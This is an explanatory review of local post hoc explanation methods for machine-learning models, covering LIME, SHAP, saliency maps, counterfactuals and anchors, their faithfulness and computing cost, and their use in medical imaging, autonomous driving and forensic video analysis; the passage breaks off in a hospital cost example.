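# Local AI explanation methods in healthcare, autonomous driving and forensic work: cost, validation and standards

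## Local explanations and the three settings

A local explanation describes why a machine-learning model gave its output for one input, such as an X-ray, a frame from a car's camera or a video clip. People ask for these explanations because many models for images and patient records pass each input through millions of adjustable numbers, too many for anyone to follow by eye. Some explanation methods probe a trained model from outside, and others trace the calculation inside it. They look for the parts of the input that counted most, or for a change that would have altered the output. An explanation computed this way, after training and separately from the model itself, is called a post hoc explanation.

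A global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all inputs, and it can differ from a local one without either being wrong. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature that matters across a whole data set may not matter in a given case, and vice versa. Age might have the most influence on a hospital's risk model overall, while the score of a 30-year-old with a dangerous potassium reading depends mainly on the potassium. An explanation that is sound for one patient therefore can't be relied on for another. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Explainability of Large Language Models* for systems that produce text, where a local explanation covers one answer and a global explanation covers how the whole model works.

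An inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of if-then rules, may need no separate explanation because its structure shows how it reaches an output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts and hospitals should prefer such models. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary American tool that forecasts re-arrest from more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age and past crimes forecast re-arrest equally well. She also objected to post hoc explanation in principle, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere, and the user cannot tell where.

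Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful measurements. She granted that deep networks bring large gains in accuracy for images and that interpretability is much harder to define there, though she expected designers to build some of it in without losing accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking. Their example is attention weights, numbers inside a language model that many researchers took for a built-in explanation until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on them.

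### Scores for each input: LIME and Shapley values

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its part in one output. LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, gets its scores by experiment. It first cuts the input into pieces that a person can recognise: words in a text, or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of pieces switched off, and runs the model on every copy. Copies that stay close to the original receive more weight. Finally it fits a simple linear formula to the outputs, with a cap on the number of pieces the formula may use, and the coefficients of that formula are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model $g$ that minimises

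$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),$$

where $f$ is the model under study, $\mathcal{L}$ is the mismatch between $f$ and $g$ on the altered copies, $\pi_x$ is the weight for closeness to the input $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME's output with a patient whom a model has classed as having flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare those weights with her own knowledge. They also report a case in which LIME revealed a flaw that a classifier's accuracy did not. The classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out messages, but the explanation for a sample message gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either topic.

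The method's inventors acknowledged two ways it can fail. If the model's behaviour is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear formula fits it well. The pieces of the input may also be the wrong units for an explanation. For example, a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a tint over the whole picture, which no single patch can explain.

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Applied to a model, a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders of adding features. Let $F$ be the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The value of feature $i$ is then

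$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in output when $i$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly those features come before $i$.

Suppose a model uses two features, A and B, and predicts a 10% risk with neither known, 30% with A alone, 20% with B alone and 60% with both. A adds 20 points when it comes first (from 10% to 30%) and 40 when it comes second (from 20% to 60%), so its value is the average, 30. B adds 10 points when it comes first and 30 when it comes second, so its value is 20. The two values sum to 50, the full rise from 10% to 60%. Alone, the features add only 20 and 10 points, so the other 20 come from their combination, and the formula gives each feature half of that. A reader who sees only the two final values cannot tell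 that the features interact.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named this use of Shapley values SHAP. They proved that, among methods that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values satisfy three desirable conditions together: the scores sum to the model's output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. They also showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values when a particular formula replaces its rule-of-thumb weights.

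The proof does not specify what "not known" means. A model that expects twenty laboratory values will not run on nineteen, so the method has to fill in the missing one. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in how they do this. One uses a fixed reference value, another uses values from randomly chosen records, and another uses values from records that resemble the case at hand. Random filling can pair a patient's systolic blood pressure with someone else's diastolic pressure, giving the model a combination that no real person could have. Different choices can yield different scores for the same patient and model. The 10% starting point in the example above therefore depends on the method's settings as much as on the patient, and a SHAP chart is incomplete without a note of those settings.

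### Heat maps for images

A saliency map is a heat map of the image regions that counted most for an output. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, draws one from inside a convolutional network, the type of image model that builds up small grids recording where in the picture each learned pattern occurs. The method runs the image through the network once. It then works backwards to find how strongly the score for the chosen class, say "pneumonia", would respond to a change in each grid of the last convolutional layer. Averaging that response over a grid gives the grid one weight:

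$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad \text{map}=\max\Bigl(0,\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr).$$

Here $y$ is the class score, $A^k$ is the $k$-th grid and $Z$ is the number of cells in it. Setting negative totals to zero leaves only the regions that contribute positively to the class score.

The procedure takes one forward pass and part of a backward one, but it requires access to the network's internals, which the buyer of a closed product may not have. The map is also coarse, measuring 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues discuss. If it were stretched over a chest film 35 centimetres wide, each cell would be 2.5 centimetres wide, enough to contain a small nodule.

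RISE needs no such access. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover the image with thousands of random masks and watch the output. Each mask starts as a small grid of zeros and ones; the method enlarges it to the size of the image with soft edges, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies it with the picture, so that some regions go dark. The model scores every masked copy. Adding up the masks, each in proportion to its score, gives the map. The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is

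$$S(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(I\odot M)\mid M(\lambda)=1\bigr],$$

where $I\odot M$ is the image $I$ under the mask $M$. Leaving the soft edges aside, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) does, this is simply the model's average output over the copies in which that pixel stayed visible. In one of the examples in the RISE paper, a network had detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" lit up over the one black sheep.

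Object detectors are harder to explain because they return many boxes, each with a position and a class, and the boxes shift when part of the image is masked. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) adapted RISE into D-RISE to handle this. For each masked copy of the image, D-RISE finds the box most similar to the one being explained and uses their similarity as the mask's weight. Similarity is the product of the boxes' overlap, the agreement of their classes and, where the detector supplies it, its confidence that the box holds any object at all. The maps showed that detectors use regions outside the box. For example, ski poles helped to detect skis, and a tap helped to detect a sink. Because the user can specify any box, D-RISE can also be applied to an object that the detector missed, where a gradient method has no output to start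 from.

Saliency maps show which parts of an image a network used, but not how it used them. Rudin illustrated this with a photograph of a husky, for which the map explaining the label "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map explaining "transverse flute".

### Counterfactuals and if-then rules

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, concerns a loan: the bank refused an applicant with an income of £30,000 and would have accepted one with £45,000. To find such a change, a computer searches for an altered input $x'$ that minimises

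$$\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x').$$

The first term pulls the output towards the desired value $y'$, and the second keeps $x'$ close to the real input $x$. The search raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is near enough to the target. For the distance $d$, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread and add up the results, which favours answers that alter only one or two features. Applied to a diabetes model with eight inputs, the method showed, for example, that one woman's risk score would have been 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level had been 154.3.

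That sentence describes the model and is not medical advice, since the search treats the inputs as independent and does not account for what insulin does in the body. A counterfactual must also be a possible input. In a law-school data set that coded race as 0 or 1, an early version of the search returned a counterfactual that changed a student's race to 0.3. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race played no part, because it captures only some of the facts on which the output depends. Images are the hardest case, because the nearest change is often a faint disturbance of the pixels that lies outside the range of real pictures. Wachter and colleagues judged in 2017 that counterfactuals for such data were not yet reliable.

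Anchors address the opposite question of which facts, held fixed, are enough to keep the output as it is. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed them in *Anchors* after noticing that readers apply LIME's weights to cases where they do not hold. For example, a reader who sees that "not" counted in favour of a positive verdict on "This movie is not bad" may expect it to do so elsewhere. An anchor is a rule, such as "if 'not' and 'bad' both occur, the model will call the sentence positive". Its precision is the share of altered copies with the same output, counting only copies that satisfy the rule, and the paper sets the threshold at 95%. Its coverage is the share of all altered copies to which the rule applies. The method starts from an empty rule and repeatedly adds the condition that gives the highest estimated precision, until the rule meets the threshold with sufficient confidence.

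Unlike a LIME explanation, an anchor specifies when it applies. However, its guarantee holds only for the kind of altered copies that the method generates, and altered pictures can be bizarre. According to the Alan Turing Institute, the search may also find no rule for a complex model, and continuous measurements have to be grouped into bands, which creates arbitrary thresholds. For example, the threshold in a rule that begins "oxygen saturation below 92%" may depend on how the bands were chosen.

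### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a human expert, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg criticize researchers for often conflating the two. In their courtroom example, a judge receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives a medical example in which a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation without checking it may choose the wrong treatment and harm the patient.

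An explanation can also look wrong but be faithful to the model, and such an explanation is valuable. For example, a classifier may recognise cars partly by the road beneath them. As Petsiuk and colleagues observed in the RISE paper, a map that highlights the road would score badly against a box a person has drawn round the car, even though it would be right about the model. Agreement with an expert's markings therefore measures plausibility, not faithfulness. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) credits RISE with smooth maps that are more consistent with human explanations, but this too is agreement with people. The smoothness comes from the soft edges of the masks, so it is not evidence about the network.

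An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because they could tell right answers from wrong ones by the highlights, even though no highlight would show how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. Such tests instead intervene on the model, for instance by deleting the top-scoring pixels and measuring how far the output falls. Because every explanation simplifies, they expect none to pass perfectly and prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and kind of input.

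The distinction matters more for language models, because they will write out a justification on request. Atakishiyev and colleagues warn that training rewards these models for producing likely text and doesn't give them access to their own internal reasoning. The justification will therefore be fluent but may have little to do with how the model reached its answer.

### Three working cases

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to estimate the probability of pneumonia from chest X-rays. The radiologist has a few minutes for each X-ray and wants a heat map explaining the estimate as soon as she opens the image. The map highlights a hazy patch in the left lung, but the classifier actually based its estimate on a marker that the portable scanner prints in the corner. Sicker patients get the portable scanner, so the marker predicts illness. The radiologist sees a finding where she would expect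 one and agrees with it. The patient gets antibiotics for an infection he does not have, and the real cause of the haze goes untreated.

The second case is an object detector in a car, which draws boxes around pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles many times a second. An engineer investigating a near miss could use its explanations and wait until the next morning for them, but an onboard safety monitor designed to slow the car when a detection rests on the wrong part of the scene would need them within a fraction of a second. Suppose the detector missed a pedestrian beside a parked van, and an incorrect explanation map leads the engineer to suspect glare. The team then collects more footage of low sun, and the next software release still has the fault.

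In the third setting, a forensic laboratory uses a tool that attributes a video to a particular camera from traces that the sensor and its software leave in the picture. The examiner reads the explanation first, then the lawyers and an opposing expert, and perhaps a jury. The laboratory has days or weeks to produce the explanation, but someone else must be able to recompute it months later and get the same result. A wrong explanation can help convict the camera's owner of filming something he never filmed. Checking whether the explanation looks plausible hardly helps to catch such errors. Sensor traces are mostly invisible and cover the whole frame, like the sepia tint that LIME's patches could not capture, so nobody in the courtroom knows in advance what a correct map would look like. People will still find a map persuasive if it happens to highlight a face.

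Computing time is the first constraint that rules out methods. With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took Petsiuk and colleagues about 70 seconds per image on a fast detector and 170 on a slower one, using a data-centre chip that newer hardware has since overtaken. In 70 seconds, a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers nearly a kilometre. Even a seven-hundredfold speed-up would leave the monitor with a delay of a tenth of a second. The engineer can spend 70 seconds on one frame but not on every frame of a drive, because an hour of video at ten frames a second would take 29 days to process.

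A method that is fast enough still needs to be tested in the domain where it will be used. The two Petsiuk papers used public collections of everyday photographs, and good results on those don't guarantee good results on X-rays, wet roads at night or images with sensor noise. Explanations also need to be tested with the people who will use them. Most of the evidence from Oliveira e Silva and colleagues concerns financial risk, where explanations raised analysts' confidence without improving their performance. Trials with radiologists and forensic examiners are needed to find out whether they would respond the same way.

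There is no common standard for when a local explanation is good enough. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* noted in 2024 that the field had no agreed measure of faithfulness, let alone a pass mark. The strictest proposed rule is Rudin's, set out in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021). It would bar a black box from a high-stakes decision unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model comes close to it in accuracy. The review predicts that this would keep black boxes out of such decisions almost entirely. A hospital, car maker or court that wants a less strict rule has to set its own threshold and defend it.

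## Deciding what an explanation must establish

Setting a threshold for an explanation requires knowing what the explanation is for, so the first step is to write down, in one sentence, the claim it has to support. "The pneumonia classifier's estimate rises when the portable scanner's marker is in the picture" is such a claim, and it can be tested by removing the marker and running the classifier again. "Explain the pneumonia classifier" is not a claim, since no result could contradict it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same advice through mathematics. It argues that once a user has defined the task concretely, simply running the model many times can outperform far more elaborate methods.

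### Different claims and the evidence they need

Claims about shortcuts are the easiest to settle, because they concern only the model. The hospital can paint out the marker on a sample of portable films, paste it onto films from the fixed scanner, and compare the estimates before and after. It should also paint out an empty corner of the same size, in case the classifier reacts to the paint. If removing the marker lowers the estimates and adding it raises them, the classifier uses the marker, whatever the heat maps show. Heat maps help earlier, when nobody yet suspects the marker. Rudin recounts a real case in which Zech and colleagues noticed that their neural network was picking up the word "portable" on X-rays.

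To override an output, the radiologist needs to know whether it is wrong for this patient. A map that accurately shows the classifier relying on the marker is a warning, but it does not prove the output wrong, because the marker does predict illness and the classifier will still be right about many patients. She also needs a record of past cases with confirmed diagnoses, because otherwise she can rely only on her impression of the map. If the classifier was wrong in 40% of the cases whose maps centred on the corner of the film, and in 8% of the others, such a map is a good reason to distrust the estimate.

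The cause of a failure is harder to establish. An engineer who believes that glare hid a pedestrian can edit the glare out of the frame and check whether the detector now finds the pedestrian. She can then add similar glare to frames in which the detector found the pedestrian. These tests show how glare affected the detector on those frames, but they don't establish why the car nearly hit someone, since the tracking software or the brakes may also have failed.

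A claim about how the world works needs still more evidence. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) argues that accurate predictions and an explanation that matches the model do not show that the model works the way the phenomenon does. For example, a model may predict sepsis accurately from a nurse's order for a blood test. A faithful explanation will give the order a high score, though ordering a test does not cause sepsis. According to the paper, such explanations can support candidate hypotheses, but only with outside corroboration.

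Contesting a decision adds a conflict of interest, since the organisation that made the decision usually supplies the explanation too. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post hoc methods are unsuitable here. Different methods, or different settings of one method, often give different explanations for the same decision, and the provider can choose the one that looks most harmless. Outsiders cannot easily detect this. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, prove upper and lower bounds on the number of queries that an auditor, or a group of users pooling their results, needs to check many decisions and explanations for consistency. A person with only one decision and its explanation cannot run this check because they have no others to compare it with.

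Someone who wants to contest a decision needs the recorded inputs, the exact version of the model, the settings of the explanation method, and a way to rerun both the model and the method. The best ground for a challenge may be a wrong entry in the record, which can be found without an explanation method.

### How much one explanation reveals

Most of these claims cover more than the one input being explained. The marker claim, for instance, covers other films, and the claim about glare covers a frame that the camera never recorded. So it matters how much an explanation for one input reveals about the model's outputs for others. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) posed this as a mathematical question in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, later retitled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*.

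Their analysis starts from what the user already knows about the model. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of all functions that the model might be, for instance all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. The user then learns the output $f(x_0)$ for an input $x_0$. That leaves the functions that fit the prediction:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}.$$

Next comes the explanation $\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)$. It leaves only the functions that would have produced the same explanation as well:

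$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}.$$

If the two sets are identical, the explanation has ruled out nothing. This is true of an explanation that merely repeats the output, which Günther and colleagues point out is perfectly faithful. Ruling out a few functions isn't enough either. A decision tree gives the same output to every input in a leaf, so its gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature, is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero at $x_0$ rules out only the trees with a boundary running exactly through $x_0$, and the remaining trees could do almost anything elsewhere.

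To compare the two sets, the paper uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. Draw $n$ inputs at random and toss a coin for each one to label it +1 or −1. Find the function in the set whose outputs agree best with the labels, record the agreement, and average over many draws:

$$R_n(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\Bigr].$$

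Here the $x_i$ are the inputs and the $\sigma_i$ their random labels. A set of functions that can match any sequence of labels does not constrain the outputs at those inputs. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})<R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$, meaning that the set of functions still possible after the explanation fits random labels less well than the set possible before it.

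Two invented risk models show how a gradient can fail this test. Both estimate a patient's risk from a potassium reading $x$ between 5 and 7:

$$f(x)=0.40+0.10\,(x-6),\qquad g(x)=f(x)-0.30\,\frac{(x-6)^2}{(x-6)^2+0.0001}.$$

At a potassium reading of 6.0, both models give a risk of 40% and have a gradient of 0.10, or ten percentage points per unit of potassium. At 6.1, $f$ gives 41% and $g$ gives 11%. A doctor who has only the output and gradient at 6.0 cannot tell which model she is using, so she cannot predict the estimate at 6.1.

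The general proof uses the same trick. For any sample of inputs with random labels, we take the function in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ that fits the labels best. We then bend it in a tiny region around $x_0$ until its gradient there matches the explanation, without changing its values at the sampled inputs. The bent function belongs to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ and fits the labels equally well, so the two complexities are equal. This bending is always possible if $\mathcal{F}$ contains every differentiable function with outputs in a fixed range.

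SHAP can also be uninformative, even though it draws on the model's outputs over much of the data. A patient's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with hers. A decision tree of unlimited depth can put each sampled input in a leaf so small that it contains no input sharing a value with hers. The tree can then fit any labels and still produce the same SHAP values for the patient. A tree with at most $K$ levels has no more than $2^K$ leaves, which is too few for this construction, and SHAP becomes informative.

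The table gives the main results from the version of September 2025.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | both the gradient and its rate of change have a limit |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a limit |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a limit |
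| Anchor with precision of 100% | (no such case) | the rule covers a positive share of inputs, even for trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual: some input with a different class | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a limit |
| Counterfactual: provably the nearest such input | (no such case) | no limit needed, even for trees of any depth or any continuous function |

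Anchors and counterfactuals are most informative when they describe a whole region. If an anchor is perfect, practically every input that satisfies its rule has the same class. If a counterfactual is proven to be the nearest, no closer input has a different class. Practical tools rarely meet either condition. They usually set the precision threshold for anchors at 95%, and their counterfactual searches return a nearby input without proving that it is the nearest.

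A developer can make a gradient informative by guaranteeing a limit on how fast it changes. If the limit is 1 per unit of potassium, the output at a distance $d$ from the patient's reading differs from the straight-line forecast by at most $d^2/2$. At 6.1 the risk must lie within half a percentage point of 41%, which rules out $g$. One unit away, the margin is 50 percentage points, so the gradient is nearly useless there. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is also informative if the model's gradients have a known limit and the developer guarantees that the explanation itself changes only slowly within a stated radius.

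The result is narrower than the paper's first title suggests. Günther and colleagues studied tabular data, and although the mathematics extends to images, they did not study the implications for images. They also used only one definition of "informative", which counts any drop in complexity, however small and whether or not it helps a doctor. The result also depends on $\mathcal{F}$. A hospital's classifier is the product of a particular training procedure, not an arbitrary function, so someone who knows more about it starts with a smaller set. Whoever relies on the explanation must then show that this knowledge is sound. Günther and colleagues conclude that, without a guarantee of simplicity or local stability, it is hard to imagine current methods being suitable for high-risk uses, including explanations under Article 86 of the EU AI Act.

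### Why a feature's score can mislead

Trained networks might behave better than the worst function in a large set. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this in a 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, after proving their own impossibility theorem for methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference inputs. A linear method treats each feature separately if the model only adds up separate effects. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the real one.

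Completeness can mislead even when there is only one feature. A model might estimate risk from potassium alone, with the lowest risk at a reading of 4 and higher risks on either side. If the average risk over the reference patients is 20% and the model gives 12% for a patient with a reading of 4.5, completeness requires a potassium score of −8 points. A doctor could take this to mean that more potassium would lower the estimate, when it would raise it. If the estimate reaches 20% at a reading of 5, the score there is zero, even though the estimate is still rising with potassium.

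The theorem shows that more features do not cure the problem. Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases near the patient's value. For any local behaviour and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model that has both, as long as the class of models includes simple functions made of straight pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size meet that condition. The score therefore cannot separate a rising model from a falling one, and any rule for reading it obeys

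$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Here specificity is the guaranteed chance of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising a falling one. A coin toss achieves 50% on both, which is the best the formula allows.

The experiments tested whether each method's scores could predict how a network's output changed when one feature moved by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They used ten networks trained on each of eight public data sets, five of tables and three of small images, with 20 test inputs from each set. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables but not on others, and every method was comparable to guessing on the images. The image result may not carry over to heat maps, because each feature was a single pixel and a radiologist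 looks at regions.

Medical researchers have relied on this interpretation. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival. A value near zero is not enough to support that conclusion, though the theorem does not prove it false.

A simple model does not guarantee sound scores either. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail on extremely simple functions if just one group of features is correlated, and it proposes scoring groups instead. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, found that LIME and local Shapley values cannot reliably detect locally important features, even with exact computation and independent features. They instead divide the inputs into regions where similar features matter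 and measure importance within each region. Like the perfect anchor, the resulting explanation describes a region rather than a single point.

Direct experiment avoids these difficulties, at a cost in model evaluations (runs of the model on one input). To test whether a feature matters within a range $\delta$, run the model at $n$ random points in that range and see whether the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$. If the output cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of the feature, the test detects a real dependence with probability

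$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n$$

and never gives a false alarm. With $L=1$, a 1% change in output and a 5% range, five evaluations give a 92% chance of detection for one feature. For ten features that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put the figure at roughly 20,000 evaluations for a chance above 90%. Testing a known suspect is much cheaper, since painting out the scanner's marker takes one extra evaluation per film. If the estimate moves, the finding needs no assumption about $L$. If it doesn't, the hospital has cleared only the changes it tried.

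### The case for models that need no explanation

If explanations of complex models are this fragile, it matters whether those models are necessary. Rudin argues that in high-stakes decisions they usually are not. Her argument has five premises, some stronger than others.

Rudin first argues that complex models are rarely more accurate than simple ones when the data are tables of meaningful measurements. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, she found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, while interpreting the results and correcting the data brought significant gains. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but an interpretable model performed equally well. Rudin suggests this happens because finite data usually leave many different models within a small margin of the best accuracy. If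 this group of models, known as the Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably contains one simple enough to read. Such a model isn't guaranteed to exist, and finding it may still take heavy computation and a specialist's time.

Her second premise is that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's outputs may use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, and the formula depended on race, but COMPAS itself may depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. The third premise is that explanations leave out too much, as with the husky and the flute. Rudin adds that researchers usually show a map only for the correct class, so readers don't see that the maps for wrong classes look the same. A hospital can ask a vendor for those maps before buying.

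The fourth premise concerns facts outside the data, such as how serious the current charge is. COMPAS does not account for this, and a judge who doesn't know that cannot adjust for it. The fifth is that people are more likely to make mistakes when using complicated models. If staff enter 130 factors with a 1% error rate for each, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error ($1-0.99^{130}$); Rudin's cautious estimate is more than half. Adding an explanation means staff have to troubleshoot two models.

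Defenders of post hoc methods can accept the premises about faithfulness and detail and still use explanations to look for faults. Leads from a heat map may often be wrong and still save work, provided that someone checks them by changing the input. Rudin comes close to conceding this when she writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed the "portable" fault. LIME similarly revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on words like "Posting". The objection about data entry applies to long forms, which an X-ray classifier does not require.

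The first premise is hardest to defend for images. Rudin's answer is a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, called prototypes, and adds up the similarities. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. The network computes its output from these comparisons, so the explanation is not post hoc. She reported in 2018 that such networks were harder to train but about as accurate as the black boxes her colleagues had derived them from.

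A prototype network can match the black box it came from and still perform worse than the best network available for the task, and results on bird images don't establish how well it would perform on chest X-rays or wet roads. It is also only partly interpretable. A user can see that the network matched one bird's throat to another, but the similarity measure is itself learned, and the display doesn't show why the two count as similar.

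A third option is to keep a complex network but limit how quickly its gradients can change, which means giving it low curvature. Günther and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers with low curvature were still highly accurate. Nobody could read such a network as a list of rules, but its gradients would be informative in the sense Günther and colleagues use. How low the curvature must be for an explanation to be useful in practice is still an open question.

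### Choosing a model and a method

These results suggest an order of work.

1. Write down the claim and the result that would refute it. If an experiment on the model or a check of the records can settle it, do that first.
2. Build the best interpretable model the team can manage, and compare it with the black box on recent local cases that neither has seen. Fix the largest acceptable loss of accuracy beforehand, and use the interpretable model if it stays within that loss.
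3. If the black box wins by more, use post hoc explanations to search for faults and confirm each suspected fault by changing the input. Rely on an explanation beyond its own input only if the developer guarantees the region in which it holds.
4. If the claim fits neither use, show no explanation and put the effort into stronger performance testing.

The comparison in step 2 is a version of a rule that Rudin proposed as a milder alternative to a ban. Organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Her 2018 figures cannot replace that comparison, because both kinds of model have changed since and the gap depends on the data. The gap is easier to assess as a number of errors. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest films a year, of which 500 show pneumonia, and the black box finds 460 of them while the interpretable model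 finds 450. Using the interpretable model would then mean ten more missed cases a year. The hospital has to weigh those against the mistakes that staff would catch because they can follow the model's reasoning. For a risk score built on twenty laboratory values, the gap may well be zero, which would leave little reason to use a black box.

Showing no explanation can be safer than showing a weak one, which may raise a user's confidence without improving the decision. The developers of the car's onboard monitor could instead measure how often the detector misses pedestrians in rain, in low sun and beside parked vans, and program the car to slow down in the conditions where the detector performs badly. The forensic laboratory could run its tool on videos from known cameras, including several of the same model, and report how often it identifies the wrong camera. An opposing expert can repeat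 that test and dispute the error rate, but she can't check a heat map in the same way because the sensor traces it highlights are invisible.

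## Estimating and reducing the computing cost

A team that decides to use a post hoc explanation next has to find out whether it can afford one. Running the model usually accounts for most of the cost, so four numbers give a fair estimate of the total time:

$$T=\frac{E\times t\times N}{P}.$$

Here $E$ is the number of model evaluations per explanation, $t$ is the time per evaluation, $N$ is the number of cases and $P$ is the number of evaluations that the hardware can run at once. We can also use the formula to calculate the time per evaluation from a published timing. For example, D-RISE's 70 seconds for 5,000 masks comes to 14 milliseconds per mask. A forensic laboratory that can explain one disputed video may not be able to explain a whole seized archive, because $N$ is then in the thousands.

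Methods differ most in $E$. The table uses example settings and assumes 1 millisecond per evaluation throughout, although large image models take longer.

| Method | Evaluations per explanation | Example setting | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map (Grad-CAM) | one, plus part of a backward pass | 1 | a few milliseconds |
| LIME | one per altered copy | 1,000 copies | 1 second |
| Counterfactual search | search steps × values of $\lambda$ tried | 200 × 10 | 2 seconds, plus backward passes |
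| Random-mask map (RISE, D-RISE) | one per mask | 5,000 masks | 5 seconds |
| Sampled SHAP | feature subsets × background records | 2,048 × 100 | 205 seconds |

The counterfactual row is for a search that can follow the model's gradient. Without the gradient, a simple search has to change each feature slightly in turn to find the best direction. With 20 features, that raises the number of evaluations from 2,000 to about 42,000.

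### A hospital example

Suppose a hospital's risk model uses 20 features and takes 1 millisecond per evaluation, and SHAP has data from 100 past patients, called background records. For each subset of known features, SHAP fills in the other features from each background record and averages the model's 100 outputs. This takes a tenth of a second per subset.

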